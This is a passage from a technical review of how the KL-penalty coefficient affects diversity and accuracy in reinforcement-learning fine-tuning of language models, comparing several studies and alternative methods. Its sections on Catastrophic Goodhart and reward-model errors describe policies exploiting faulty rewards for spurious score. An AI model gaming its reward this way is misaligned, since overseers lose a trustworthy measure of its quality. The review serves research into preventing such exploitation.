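The target policy cannot easily explain this. As beta grows, the target approaches the reference, which here was the more varied imitation-trained model. If training reaches its target, a large enough beta must therefore restore the lost variety. Kirk and colleagues saw no sign of this at beta = 1, twenty times their usual value, which suggests that these runs ended some way from their targets. They didn't establish why. The sweep covers only one task and four values, and their diversity measures found no clear differences in a first attempt on instruction-following models, whose answers are longer. The sweep shows that raising beta doesn't automatically restore diversity,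 but it doesn't rule out that it sometimes can.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the form of the penalty. The KL divergence is the difference of two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's outputs, which is low when the policy writes what the reference finds likely. An ordinary penalty gives both the weight beta. Slocum and colleagues weight them separately and maximise

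E[r] + α · H(π) − beta · H(π, π_ref)

The target policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α), the same target that GX-Chen and colleagues derived for a KL penalty plus an entropy bonus with coefficient α − β.

Slocum and colleagues base their argument for a larger α on how reward models are trained. Standard training sets the difference between two answers' rewards to the log odds that people prefer one to the other. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher. With an ordinary KL penalty and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the target policy favors A by 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 0.1, the top of the range they describe as usual (0.01 to 0.1), those odds are about a million to one, so the answer that 20% of people prefer almost never appears in the model's output. With α = 1, the policy splits 80 to 20 between A and B, which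 matches the population.

However, much of the disagreement in preference data may be noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dialogue data that Slocum and colleagues used, and they accept that exaggerating the majority view can be useful when disagreement is noise, just as taking a majority vote is. They found that their method worked best with α somewhere between beta and 1.

The experiments used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits the policy to pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling from it or training a separate reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and β fixed at 0.1, raising α/β from 1 to as much as 11 increased diversity but eventually lowered quality. Raising α gave a better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to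 get more varied text, which flattens the distribution over each next token.

Variety also helped with hard problems. On grade-school mathematics problems that a comparison model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, their method solved 10% more than standard DPO when each model had 128 attempts. Standard DPO was best on easy and medium problems. An α/beta of 1.2 did relatively well throughout, which is odd if one takes the formula literally, because an 80–20 preference at that setting still leads to odds of about 100,000 to one. The trained policies were probably far from their targets, as in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues.

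A beta of 0.1 gives the KL penalty's entropy term too little weight against the reward, which is a more exact explanation of the diversity loss than calling the penalty itself a cause, as Slocum and colleagues do. Setting beta to 1 would also give the 80–20 split in the example, but it would tie the policy ten times as strongly to the reference. Separate weights avoid this, but an α above beta flattens the reference. In the formula, the nonsense string that put a policy 166 nats from its reference is at a disadvantage of only 15 nats when α/beta is 11. Even so, Slocum and colleagues report that their models never produced mostly nonsense.

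One of the two studies kept the KL coefficient, beta, fixed throughout its sweep, so it provides no evidence about the effect of a stronger penalty. In the other, Kirk and colleagues did test a stronger penalty, and diversity fell.

### When the errors have heavy tails

A larger beta can fail to protect quality for a reason unrelated to training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a learned reward is sometimes wrong by a very large amount. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes their model, which splits the reward into the true utility of an output and an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare among the reference's outputs more slowly than any exponential.

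The reasoning can be followed with a small calculation. Suppose the share of the reference's outputs with an error above t is 1/t². One output in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy moves 1% of its probability onto those outputs and otherwise copies the reference. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more. Its KL is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats.

Beta would have to be above 120 for the penalty to cancel the gain. The policy can also shift probability to rarer outputs with larger errors. Only one output in a trillion has an error above a million, but moving 0.1% of the probability there adds 1,000 to the reward at a KL of 0.02 nats. The gain is a hundred times larger than before and the KL is smaller, so no fixed beta is large enough. At least 99% of the outputs are unchanged, and average utility is almost the same. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is named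 for this outcome, in which the reward is arbitrarily high but utility is no better than the base model's.

The objective also favors going beyond 1%. If the policy moves all its probability onto the outputs with errors above 1,000, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. At beta = 0.1, the penalty is then 1.4, compared with a reward of 1,000.

If the error instead has a light tail, such as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, outputs with errors above 1,000 are so rare that moving 1% of the probability to them adds about 5,000 nats of KL divergence. An exponential tail is the borderline case. If the share of outputs with errors above t is exp(−t), each point of spurious reward requires about one nat, so the penalty outweighs the spurious reward only when beta is above 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, relaxing the penalty lets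 the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility.

The heavy-tailed case is less worrying in practice than in theory for two reasons. First, the number of answers of limited length is finite, so a real reward model has a highest score and a target policy exists for every positive beta, though this helps little if the highest score is enormous. Second, a policy has to find the faulty outputs before it can favour them. Kirk and colleagues' runs generated 192,000 summaries each, so an output that the reference policy writes once in a million times would probably never appear, unless partial versions of it also scored well and led the policy there step by step.

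The gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured don't fit neatly into either the heavy-tailed or the light-tailed case. The scores rose substantially before they fell, so the policies did gain real quality, but with light-tailed, independent errors the scores should not have fallen. Gao and colleagues made a similar argument for normally distributed quality and noise. In that case a fixed fraction of any increase in proxy score is genuine (half, if quality and noise have equal variance), so the gold score can only rise with the proxy. They attribute the decline mainly to a change in the outputs themselves. A reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the range where that was true, so its error depends on which outputs the policy now produces.

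This suggests constraining something other than KL. A KL penalty grows with the policy's distance from the reference, whether or not the reward model is reliable at that distance. Behaviour-supported regularisation would instead keep the policy to the kinds of outputs that the reward model's training data cover, and let it move freely among them. Capping how much more probable any output can become has a related effect. Best-of-n sampling has such a cap, because it can make an output at most n times as probable as it is under the reference. With n = 16 and the 1/t² tail above, it can raise the average error to at most 16 times its value under the reference, however far out the tail goes. Neither constraint does much to preserve diversity. In the four-answer example, a policy that always gives answer D satisfies the first constraint because the training data cover D well, and it makes D only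 20 times as probable as before.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

Using a gold reward model let Gao and colleagues score every checkpoint of every run, which they needed to do to compare betas at equal KL. The gold scores are good evidence of the error a small model makes when it learns from a larger model's labels, but they don't show whether the larger model is right about people. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since labellers can themselves prefer an answer that only looks right. The gold and proxy models were also built alike, so they may share errors that a policy could exploit without lowering the gold score. People might therefore have started to object at a lower KL than the one at which the gold scores peaked. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues advise against extrapolating to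 policies that could.

Using real human labels solves only part of the problem. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a policy against one model, its gains stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This comparison exposes errors that come from the particular labels in one half, but not errors the labellers made consistently, because those appear in both halves.

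A stronger outside judge can also give misleading results. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries and checked it against two human labellers on 25 inputs per test set. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's summary to the reference summary 24% of the time and the imitation-trained model's 8% of the time, whereas the human labellers preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

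## Experiments with verifiable rewards

When a checker grades the answers, a higher score nearly always means a better answer, so researchers can compare values of beta by accuracy on mathematics and code without a second judge. Yue and colleagues started the debate about lost variety by finding that base models overtake trained ones on pass@k when k is large. The target policy for a binary reward can't cause this on training prompts, so a larger beta can help only by changing how training proceeds or by limiting how much its effects carry over to other prompts.

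### Narrowing with and without a penalty

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several algorithms. Each run made 20 passes over the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight sampled answers per problem, and any KL penalty compared the policy with the starting model. Olympiad is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2024 is a 30-problem exam. Their version of REINFORCE, an older algorithm, raises the probability of each correct sample and lowers that of each wrong one, with no penalty or clipping. AGPO is their own algorithm.

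| Training | Beta | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | Olympiad pass@256 | AIME 2024 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 63.1% | 96.7% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| GRPO | 0.005 | 76.2% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| PPO | 0.001 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| REINFORCE | no penalty | 74.1% | 92.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| AGPO | 0 | 77.2% | 96.6% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| AGPO | 0.0005 | 76.8% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 76.4% |
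| AGPO | 0.001 | 76.3% | 96.3% | 74.4% | 76.6% |

On MATH, the base model matches the GRPO policy at about eight attempts and leads by two points at 256. On Olympiad, it needs 64 attempts to overtake the GRPO policy, and on AIME 2024 it is still behind at 256. A penalty of 0.005 therefore didn't prevent a loss of coverage that AGPO almost avoided with no penalty. However, the two runs differ in both algorithm and penalty, and Xu and colleagues report GRPO only at 0.005, so the table doesn't show whether GRPO would have lost more coverage without its penalty.

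The three AGPO rows differ only in beta. Pass@1 falls with each increase in beta on all five benchmarks tested, including the two not shown here. The total drop from beta = 0 to beta = 0.001 is between 0.9 and 1.6 points. Over the same range, pass@256 either stays the same or falls by at most 0.9 points. All five benchmarks test the same three trained models, so their agreement on the order of pass@1 is weak evidence that repeating the training would give the same order.

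The differences in pass@256 are too small to interpret. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, a gap of 0.2 points is about a sixteenth of one problem. With 256 samples per problem, pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once, so a single evaluation can only give a multiple of about 3.3 points. Since 76.8 isn't one, these figures probably average several evaluations.

Even the largest of these betas is tiny. AGPO scores correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, subtracts the group's mean, divides by √(σ² + 4), and then subtracts another 1 from the advantage of every wrong answer. The penalty is weighed against the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers, which is about 1.9 in AGPO. This makes the stated beta equivalent to one about half as large on a reward of 0 or 1. At a stated beta of 0.001, a policy 20 nats from the reference incurs a penalty equivalent to one percentage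 point of accuracy. The experiment supports the claim that raising beta from 0 to 0.001 slightly reduces accuracy without improving coverage, but it has little bearing on a beta of 0.01 or 0.1.

By the same calculation, REINFORCE has a gap of exactly 2, so on average it pushes the policy in nearly the same direction as AGPO, and almost as hard. Yet it lost 4.4 points of pass@256 on MATH, while AGPO lost 0.1. Most of that difference presumably comes from sampling noise, clipping, or the way the two algorithms weight long answers. Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on sampling noise. Raising the probability of a sampled correct answer takes probability from correct answers that weren't sampled, whereas lowering the probability of a wrong answer frees probability for all other answers. These effects balance over many samples but may not in a group of eight. This imbalance resembles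 the random drift that Rad and colleagues describe.

### Entropy and the variety of solutions

These runs also show that token entropy is only a loose measure of useful variety in a policy's answers. The entropy of the REINFORCE policy fell to nearly zero on the MATH test set, but its success rate on MATH was 74.1% with one attempt per problem and 92.3% with 256, so it still produced both right and wrong answers to some problems. On Olympiad, its pass@256 was slightly higher than that of GRPO or PPO.

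A policy with low entropy per token can still produce varied answers if the answers are long. An average entropy of 0.01 nats per token, which looks like collapse on a training dashboard, adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. That is the entropy of a choice among about 150 equally likely answers.

AGPO shows the opposite mismatch, since its entropy stayed above the base model's but its pass@256 on MATH was no higher. Raising beta until the entropy curve looks healthy may therefore preserve only variety of wording.

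### Fewer strategies, sometimes wider coverage

Cheng and colleagues directly measured how many different strategies a model uses. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, then sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the base and trained models. The questions came from six benchmarks. A language model extracted the strategy behind each answer and grouped answers that shared one, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic. The mean number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the fall, 0.38 to 0.78). On one coding question, which asks for the smallest difference between array elements a given distance apart, the base model used three strategies and the trained model used only binary search.

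Their description of the training set-up gives the learning rate, clipping range and batch sizes but no KL coefficient, so we can't link the fall in the number of strategies to any particular beta.

Training removed some strategies, but about 13% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question had used. On one coding question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search. These strategies may not have been new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

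Coverage increased in some cases and decreased in others. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after training on mathematics, with 1,024 samples per problem. CodeContests contains programming problems, GPQA-Diamond contains multiple-choice science questions, and BoxNet is a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, trained | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, trained |
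|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Some of these changes mean less than they appear to. The fall on AIME 2024 and the rise on AIME 2025 are each a difference of two problems. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. The base model scored 91% at 16 attempts and the trained model 84%, both below random guessing. The trained model's lower score may only mean that it chooses the same option more consistently.

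The 17-point gain on BoxNet is harder to dismiss. Pass@1024 is most sensitive to problems that a model solves about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, pass@1 hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 19% to 87%. The effect appears in isolation in Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was trained on the same mathematics problems. On BoxNet, its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30% even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

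The training data can also determine whether coverage widens or narrows. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems, Qwen's pass@1 on CodeContests rose further, to 31.6%, but its coverage narrowed, with pass@1024 dropping to 60.5%, below the base model's. Training narrowed coverage in most of the mathematics results in both this study and that of Yue and colleagues, but it does not always do so.

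### Sparse rewards and reused samples

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) provides the clearest case of a run that fails without a penalty. The models are two-layer transformers that start from random weights and are trained to write a string of 0s and 1s in reverse. They receive a reward only if the whole string is correct. The GRPO runs sample eight answers to each of 100 prompts, then train on each batch four times. The table shows the share of strings with any mistake at the end of training.

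| String length | Chance of a correct first guess | Error, beta = 0.04 | Error, beta = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Each string has one correct reversal, so the experiment can't measure diversity, and collapse here means a failure to learn. The KL penalty also differs from the one used in the rest of this literature. The models had no pretrained model to stay close to, so Kaddour used the policy that had just generated the batch as the reference. This penalty limits how far each update moves the policy, much as PPO's clipping does, and these runs also used clipping.

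Two further tests, on strings of length 8 with groups of 32, help explain why the penalty mattered. At the start of training, about 90% of the groups contained no correct answer, so they contributed only the penalty to the update. When Kaddour dropped every group whose rewards were all equal, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Apparently, the few groups with a correct answer change weights that all prompts share, and the penalty on the other groups keeps those changes from damaging the rest of the policy.

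The other test varied the number of times GRPO trained on each batch. With a single pass, the error was 4.3%. If a pass is one gradient step, the policy and its reference are identical when that step begins, so the gradient of the penalty is zero and the run is effectively unpenalised. The run still learned, which would mean that the failure at beta = 0 required the reuse of old samples, not just a sparse reward.

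The numbers are noisy, however. Two passes gave an error of 37.6%, four gave 6.3% and sixteen gave 1.1%, with no obvious reason for the jump at two. The same setting ended at 12.7% over ten random seeds and 6.3% over thirty. This variation is far too small to explain the gap between 14.5% and 66.6%, but smaller differences aren't reliable.

Kaddour's own algorithm has a coefficient with the same role as beta, which weights the KL from the policy that generated the batch against standardised scores. On strings of length 10 with partial credit for each correct token, runs with coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 all reached 1% error within 141 steps, while a run with a coefficient of 4 took 260. Because this reference moves along with the policy, a large coefficient slows learning without capping it, which may be why the eightfold range from 0.25 to 2 made so little difference. The choice of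 coefficient may matter more with a frozen reference.

### A reward that checks the wrong thing

An exact checker can still reward something other than what the developer wants. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to move through simulated rooms until its view matched a target image. An episode succeeds only if the model stops at exactly the right position and angle. In one set of GRPO runs, though, the model saw isolated moments from an expert's routes without moving through the rooms itself. It earned 1 for naming the expert's next action, 0.1 for a different action in a valid reply, and 0 for a malformed reply. The reference model was the checkpoint where GRPO began, which had already learned to imitate those routes.

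That checkpoint succeeded in 24.8% of 500 test episodes. After GRPO, the success rate fell to 15.0% at beta = 0.05 and 9.4% at beta = 0.01. The share of stops made in the wrong place rose from 2.4% to 10.9% at beta = 0.05 and 23.5% at beta = 0.01. Li and colleagues did not measure variety, so these runs don't show whether the policy lost modes.

The policy at beta = 0.01 matched the expert's action 72% of the time. If each decision were independently right 72% of the time, an episode of six decisions would succeed 14% of the time and one of sixteen about 0.5%. The measured success rates were 17% for tasks within one room and 2% for tasks across several. The training data also covered only positions along the expert's path, so it included no examples of recovering from a mistake.

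The larger beta did less damage because it kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as it would with a faulty learned reward. Training made the policy worse at both values, so a beta large enough to prevent all change would have beaten both. The target policy can't explain the difference between them, because at either beta it would output the expert's action almost every time on the training prompts. The trained policy at beta = 0.01 was far from doing so.

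Changing the reward helped far more than changing beta. In a second set of runs, the model acted in the simulator and earned rewards for getting closer to the target and for stopping there. With beta still at 0.01 and a stronger starting checkpoint, success rose from 50.8% to 51.4%. The learning rate was a tenth of the earlier one, so part of the improvement may have come from the policy moving less. But the simulator reward also improved the untrained model, raising success from 0 to 26.2%, while training on isolated moments raised it from 2.8% to 3.6%.

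### Which differences could explain the conflict

The penalty slightly lowered accuracy in the AGPO runs, made learning possible in the string-reversal runs, and limited the harm in the navigation runs. These studies differ in nearly everything besides beta, and evidence supports only some of those differences as explanations for the varying results.

Reuse of old samples has the most support as an explanation for why the KL penalty helps in some experiments and not in others. In Kaddour's runs, the penalty mattered when the policy trained on each batch several times. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern with a frozen reference model. A small penalty kept training stable when the samples came from an older copy of the policy, but it did not help on another task with fresh samples. Neither study varied beta and sample age independently on the same task.

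Low success at the start is a plausible second cause, but it is hard to separate from the first. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 63% of MATH test problems at the first attempt, so most of its groups would contain correct answers. The string-reversal models start with a success rate below 1%. Kaddour varied the difficulty by changing the string length, but the penalised runs also got worse on longer strings, and at the two longest lengths the unpenalised error was too close to 100% to show a trend.

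Xu and colleagues attribute a different failure to low initial success. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved almost no AIME 2025 problems on the first attempt, and after training by any method its coverage there stayed well below the base model's. They argue that correct samples were too rare to learn from. But the training problems came from MATH, not AIME, so the loss on AIME looks more like the carry-over between prompts that Cheng and colleagues describe in their theory. The initial success rate also doesn't determine by itself whether coverage rises or falls. In the measurements on Qwen, coverage rose on BoxNet, where initial success was low, and moved in opposite directions on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 from similar starting points.

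The length of training could hide a benefit of the penalty. Xu and colleagues mention that performance at beta = 0 declines noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps, and that a minimal penalty keeps training stable. Twenty passes in batches of 1,024 problems, with four updates per batch, come to nearly 600 gradient steps, so the decline may occur within their runs. If their scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, the comparison leaves out the instability that a penalty might prevent. Continuing the runs at beta = 0 and 0.001 well past 600 steps would test this.

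Repeating the training problems may matter as well as the length of training. The GRPO runs of Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million answers and those in the AGPO study about 1.2 million, but Cheng and colleagues went through their problems roughly twice and the AGPO study 20 times. On MATH, the base model caught up with the trained model at around eight attempts in the AGPO study, but only somewhere between 64 and 256 in the runs of Cheng and colleagues. This is only a hypothesis, because the base models also differ.

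The three studies that varied beta each used a different reference policy: the starting model, an imitation-trained checkpoint, and the policy from a moment earlier in training. None of them changed only the reference, so its effect remains untested. The effect of the algorithm is also untested. Checking Xu and colleagues' claim that AGPO needs a smaller penalty than GRPO would require running both at the same betas, including 0.

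## Experiments that change the reward or the divergence instead of beta

Some losses of variety remain at every setting of beta.

In one such case, a prompt has two correct answers, which the reference model gives 30% and 5% of the time, and a checker gives each a reward of 1. By the odds formula, the target policy gives the first answer six times as often as the second at every beta.

The other case is a wide range of rewards among good answers. Suppose the reference gives a bad answer (reward 0.3) 80% of the time, a plainer acceptable answer (reward 0.5) 10% of the time, and a better acceptable answer (reward 1.0) 10% of the time. For the plainer answer to be ten times as common as the bad one, beta must be at most 0.046, and the better answer is then about 57,000 times as common as the plainer one. Raising beta to 0.22 reduces that ratio to about 10 to 1, but the policy then gives the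 bad answer about 23% of the time.

Researchers have responded by changing the rewards, by changing the divergence, or by controlling entropy and strategies directly.

### MARA: a bonus for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards with a method they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold for a good reward. Among the sampled outputs that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every output y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

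r(z) + beta · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

and the others keep their original reward. In the first case above, the 30% answer is the anchor. At beta = 0.1, the rare answer's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 · ln 6 = 1.179. The target weights are 0.30 · e^10 and 0.05 · e^11.79, which are both about 6,608, so each correct answer gets just under 50%. The wrong answers share 0.005%.

The bonus works because it cancels π_ref(y) from the weight of every good output. Subtracting the usual KL penalty from the new reward leaves a constant minus beta · log π(y), so among good outputs MARA turns the penalty into an entropy bonus with coefficient beta. Beta still controls how strongly training pushes the good outputs towards equal probability, an effect that disappears at beta = 0, and how much probability the bad outputs keep.

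In the simplest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, across a range of betas and random seeds. Many of the MARA runs wrote both about equally often. When two answers have equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the reference model's odds between them, so an ordinary run that never writes the second number is probably less diverse than its target. MARA seems to help here partly by counteracting the drift of gradient ascent.

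Results on open-ended chat are more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one reward model and scored it with another. The score from the second reward model was 1.28 for an ordinary policy-gradient baseline, 1.45 for MARA with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 for MARA with a forward-KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.88, 4.14 and 4.62, in the same order, with standard errors of about 0.25. Only the forward-KL version's improvement over the baseline is clearly larger than the noise. On a drug-design task, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but a measure of broad structural variety fell from 67 to 59.

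MARA needs no extra model and adds almost no computation, but it relies heavily on the threshold. It ignores reward differences above the threshold, so it would give the plainer and the better answer in the second case equal probability. It also removes the reference's protection against bad outputs that pass the threshold. If a learned reward scores a nonsense string above the threshold, the bonus offsets the string's low reference probability, and the target gives it the same probability as any good answer. And because MARA equalizes probability across individual outputs, a method with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a thousand times the probability of a method with one.

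### Dividing the reward by how common the outcome is

Inverse probability scaling works with outcomes, such as final answers, instead of whole texts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group, with a floor to prevent extreme values. Suppose nine answers in a group of ten give outcome A, one gives outcome B, and all ten are correct. In ordinary GRPO the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. With the scaling, the reward is 1/0.9 = 1.11 for each A and 1/0.1 = 10 for the B. GRPO's normalisation then gives advantages of −0.33 and +3.0, so the update moves probability from A to B.

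Without a KL penalty, this process settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. For the earlier prompt with rewards of 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the shares are 0%, 30%, 33% and 37%. This spreads probability across the good outcomes, but it requires bad outcomes to score almost exactly zero. Adding a hundred bad outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each would give them 79% of the probability together. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the shares, which it doesn't do under a KL penalty.

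Sinha and colleagues describe beta's remaining role as interpolation between the reward-proportional policy and the reference. For the correct answers at 30% and 5%, balancing the gradients of the scaled reward and the penalty gives shares of 52% and 48% at beta = 0.1. At beta = 1 the shares are 52% and 31%, with 17% left on wrong answers. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation would shift these numbers.)

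They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the share of those answers found in samples from each trained model. All runs included a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. FlowRL is another method meant to match a reward-based distribution.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
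| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains in variety are the largest in this section, but they depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, recovery with groups of 4 was 17.6%, barely above ordinary GRPO. With the floor fixed at one value, recovery was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

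On the drug-design task ALL-AMIDE, Sinha and colleagues report that the standard algorithm, REINVENT, found about 1 good molecule in 5,000 attempts, while their method found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues took their ALL-AMIDE reward from the same source, but their REINVENT runs needed only about 1,430 attempts to find 100 good molecules at the same threshold. The baselines clearly differ in some way, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

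Sinha and colleagues also overstate their theoretical claim that maximising expected reward inevitably leads to collapse, even between equally good outcomes. In their equation, the log odds between two correct outcomes grow at a rate of (p_i − p_j) · (1 − s), where p_i and p_j are the outcomes' probabilities and s is the success rate. This drift slows as the success rate rises, and a run of ordinary length may end well before collapse. They also say that KL regularisation doesn't change the dynamics, but a KL penalty adds a term to the objective, and the policy that maximises the penalised objective keeps both outcomes.

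The main drawback is that someone must define what counts as an outcome. If every text is its own outcome, each has the same frequency in the group, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the scaling. If the outcome is the final number in a mathematics problem, all correct solutions share it, and the method does not preserve different ways of reaching that number. The method also doesn't work with PPO's value function.

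### Forward KL as a penalty and as a distance to a target

Several groups attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. They call the reverse KL mode-seeking because it increases little when the policy drops a mode, whereas the forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability on that mode approaches zero.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that this contrast comes from fitting models too simple to match their target. A flexible enough model reaches the same target by minimising either divergence. They also show that replacing a reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL one changes the target but doesn't make it varied. Using k3 in the loss leads to the same new target. This target also preserves the reference's odds between answers with equal rewards, so the correct answers with reference probabilities of 30% and 5% stay at 6 to 1 at every beta.

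Their objection applies to a forward KL from the reference used as a penalty on a reward. One can instead choose a target distribution and minimise the forward KL from it to the policy, with no separate reward term, which amounts to imitating samples from the target. If the target is the filtered reference, the best policy still has 6-to-1 odds, but the forward KL penalises different mistakes heavily during training.

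Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use this approach with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL, at α = 0, to reverse KL, at α = 1. For α between these values, the divergence between the policy π and the filtered reference f is

(1 − Σ π(y)^α · f(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

In the checker example, the filtered reference puts 60% on B, 30% on C and 10% on D. The table compares a policy that always answers B with one that keeps this 6:3:1 ratio but is wrong 10% of the time.

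| α | Always B | Varied, with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | infinite | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 0.51 | infinite |

The varied policy is closer to the target at α = 0.5, but the collapsed one is closer at α = 0.9. Dymetman says that ordinary KL-regularised training cannot use the filtered reference directly as its target because the value in the last row is infinite.

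Training uses a modified reward of (f(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, capped at a maximum, where π is the policy and f is the filtered reference. If the policy gives a correct answer 0.1% of the time and the filtered reference gives it 10% of the time, the modified reward is 9 at α = 0.5 and 0.58 at α = 0.9. A correct answer that the policy already gives as often as the filtered reference does gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. As α approaches 1, all correct answers get nearly the same reward and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty.

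Kruszewski and colleagues compared their method with several others on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check, using pass@1 and pass@256. Low values of α gave the highest pass@256, and high values gave the highest pass@1. α therefore controls the tradeoff between accuracy and variety in place of beta, which the objective doesn't contain.

The method needs a reliable judgment of whether each output is correct, and calculating f requires the reference model's success rate on every prompt. Estimating that rate takes many samples when the prompt is hard. If the success rate is 1%, a batch of 100 samples from the reference model contains no correct answer 37% of the time.

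### Rehearsing what the reference already solves

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use a forward KL from the reference, which looks like the penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues criticised. Their method, DPH-RL, splits the prompts into two sets before training. The first set contains prompts that the reference nearly always solves, each with a stored correct answer. The loss on this set is only the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient η that has the same role as beta. On the remaining prompts, the model trains on the reward with no penalty.

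This split largely answers the objection. On a solved prompt there is no reward to balance against the forward KL, so the policy is trained only to match the reference, which amounts to rehearsing stored answers. Rehearsal can also counter the effect Cheng and colleagues described, in which learning on one problem removes a strategy needed for another.

A second version of DPH-RL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2. The bound makes training more stable but gives weaker protection to answers the policy has almost stopped producing. If the policy gives a stored answer one hundredth of its reference probability, the forward KL pushes that probability back up about 50 times as strongly as the Jensen–Shannon loss.

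In experiments on mathematics and database queries with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, both versions of DPH-RL improved on GRPO in pass@1 and pass@k. Models trained with a reverse KL, or without a penalty, still solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. On tasks unlike the training data, the reverse KL did worse than no penalty. These results don't show that the direction of the KL alone caused the gain, because DPH-RL also stops rewarding the model on easy prompts, where drift towards the most common answer would bring little benefit. DPH-RL requires a round of sampling before training, but it no longer needs the reference model in memory during the run.

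### Matching shares within a group

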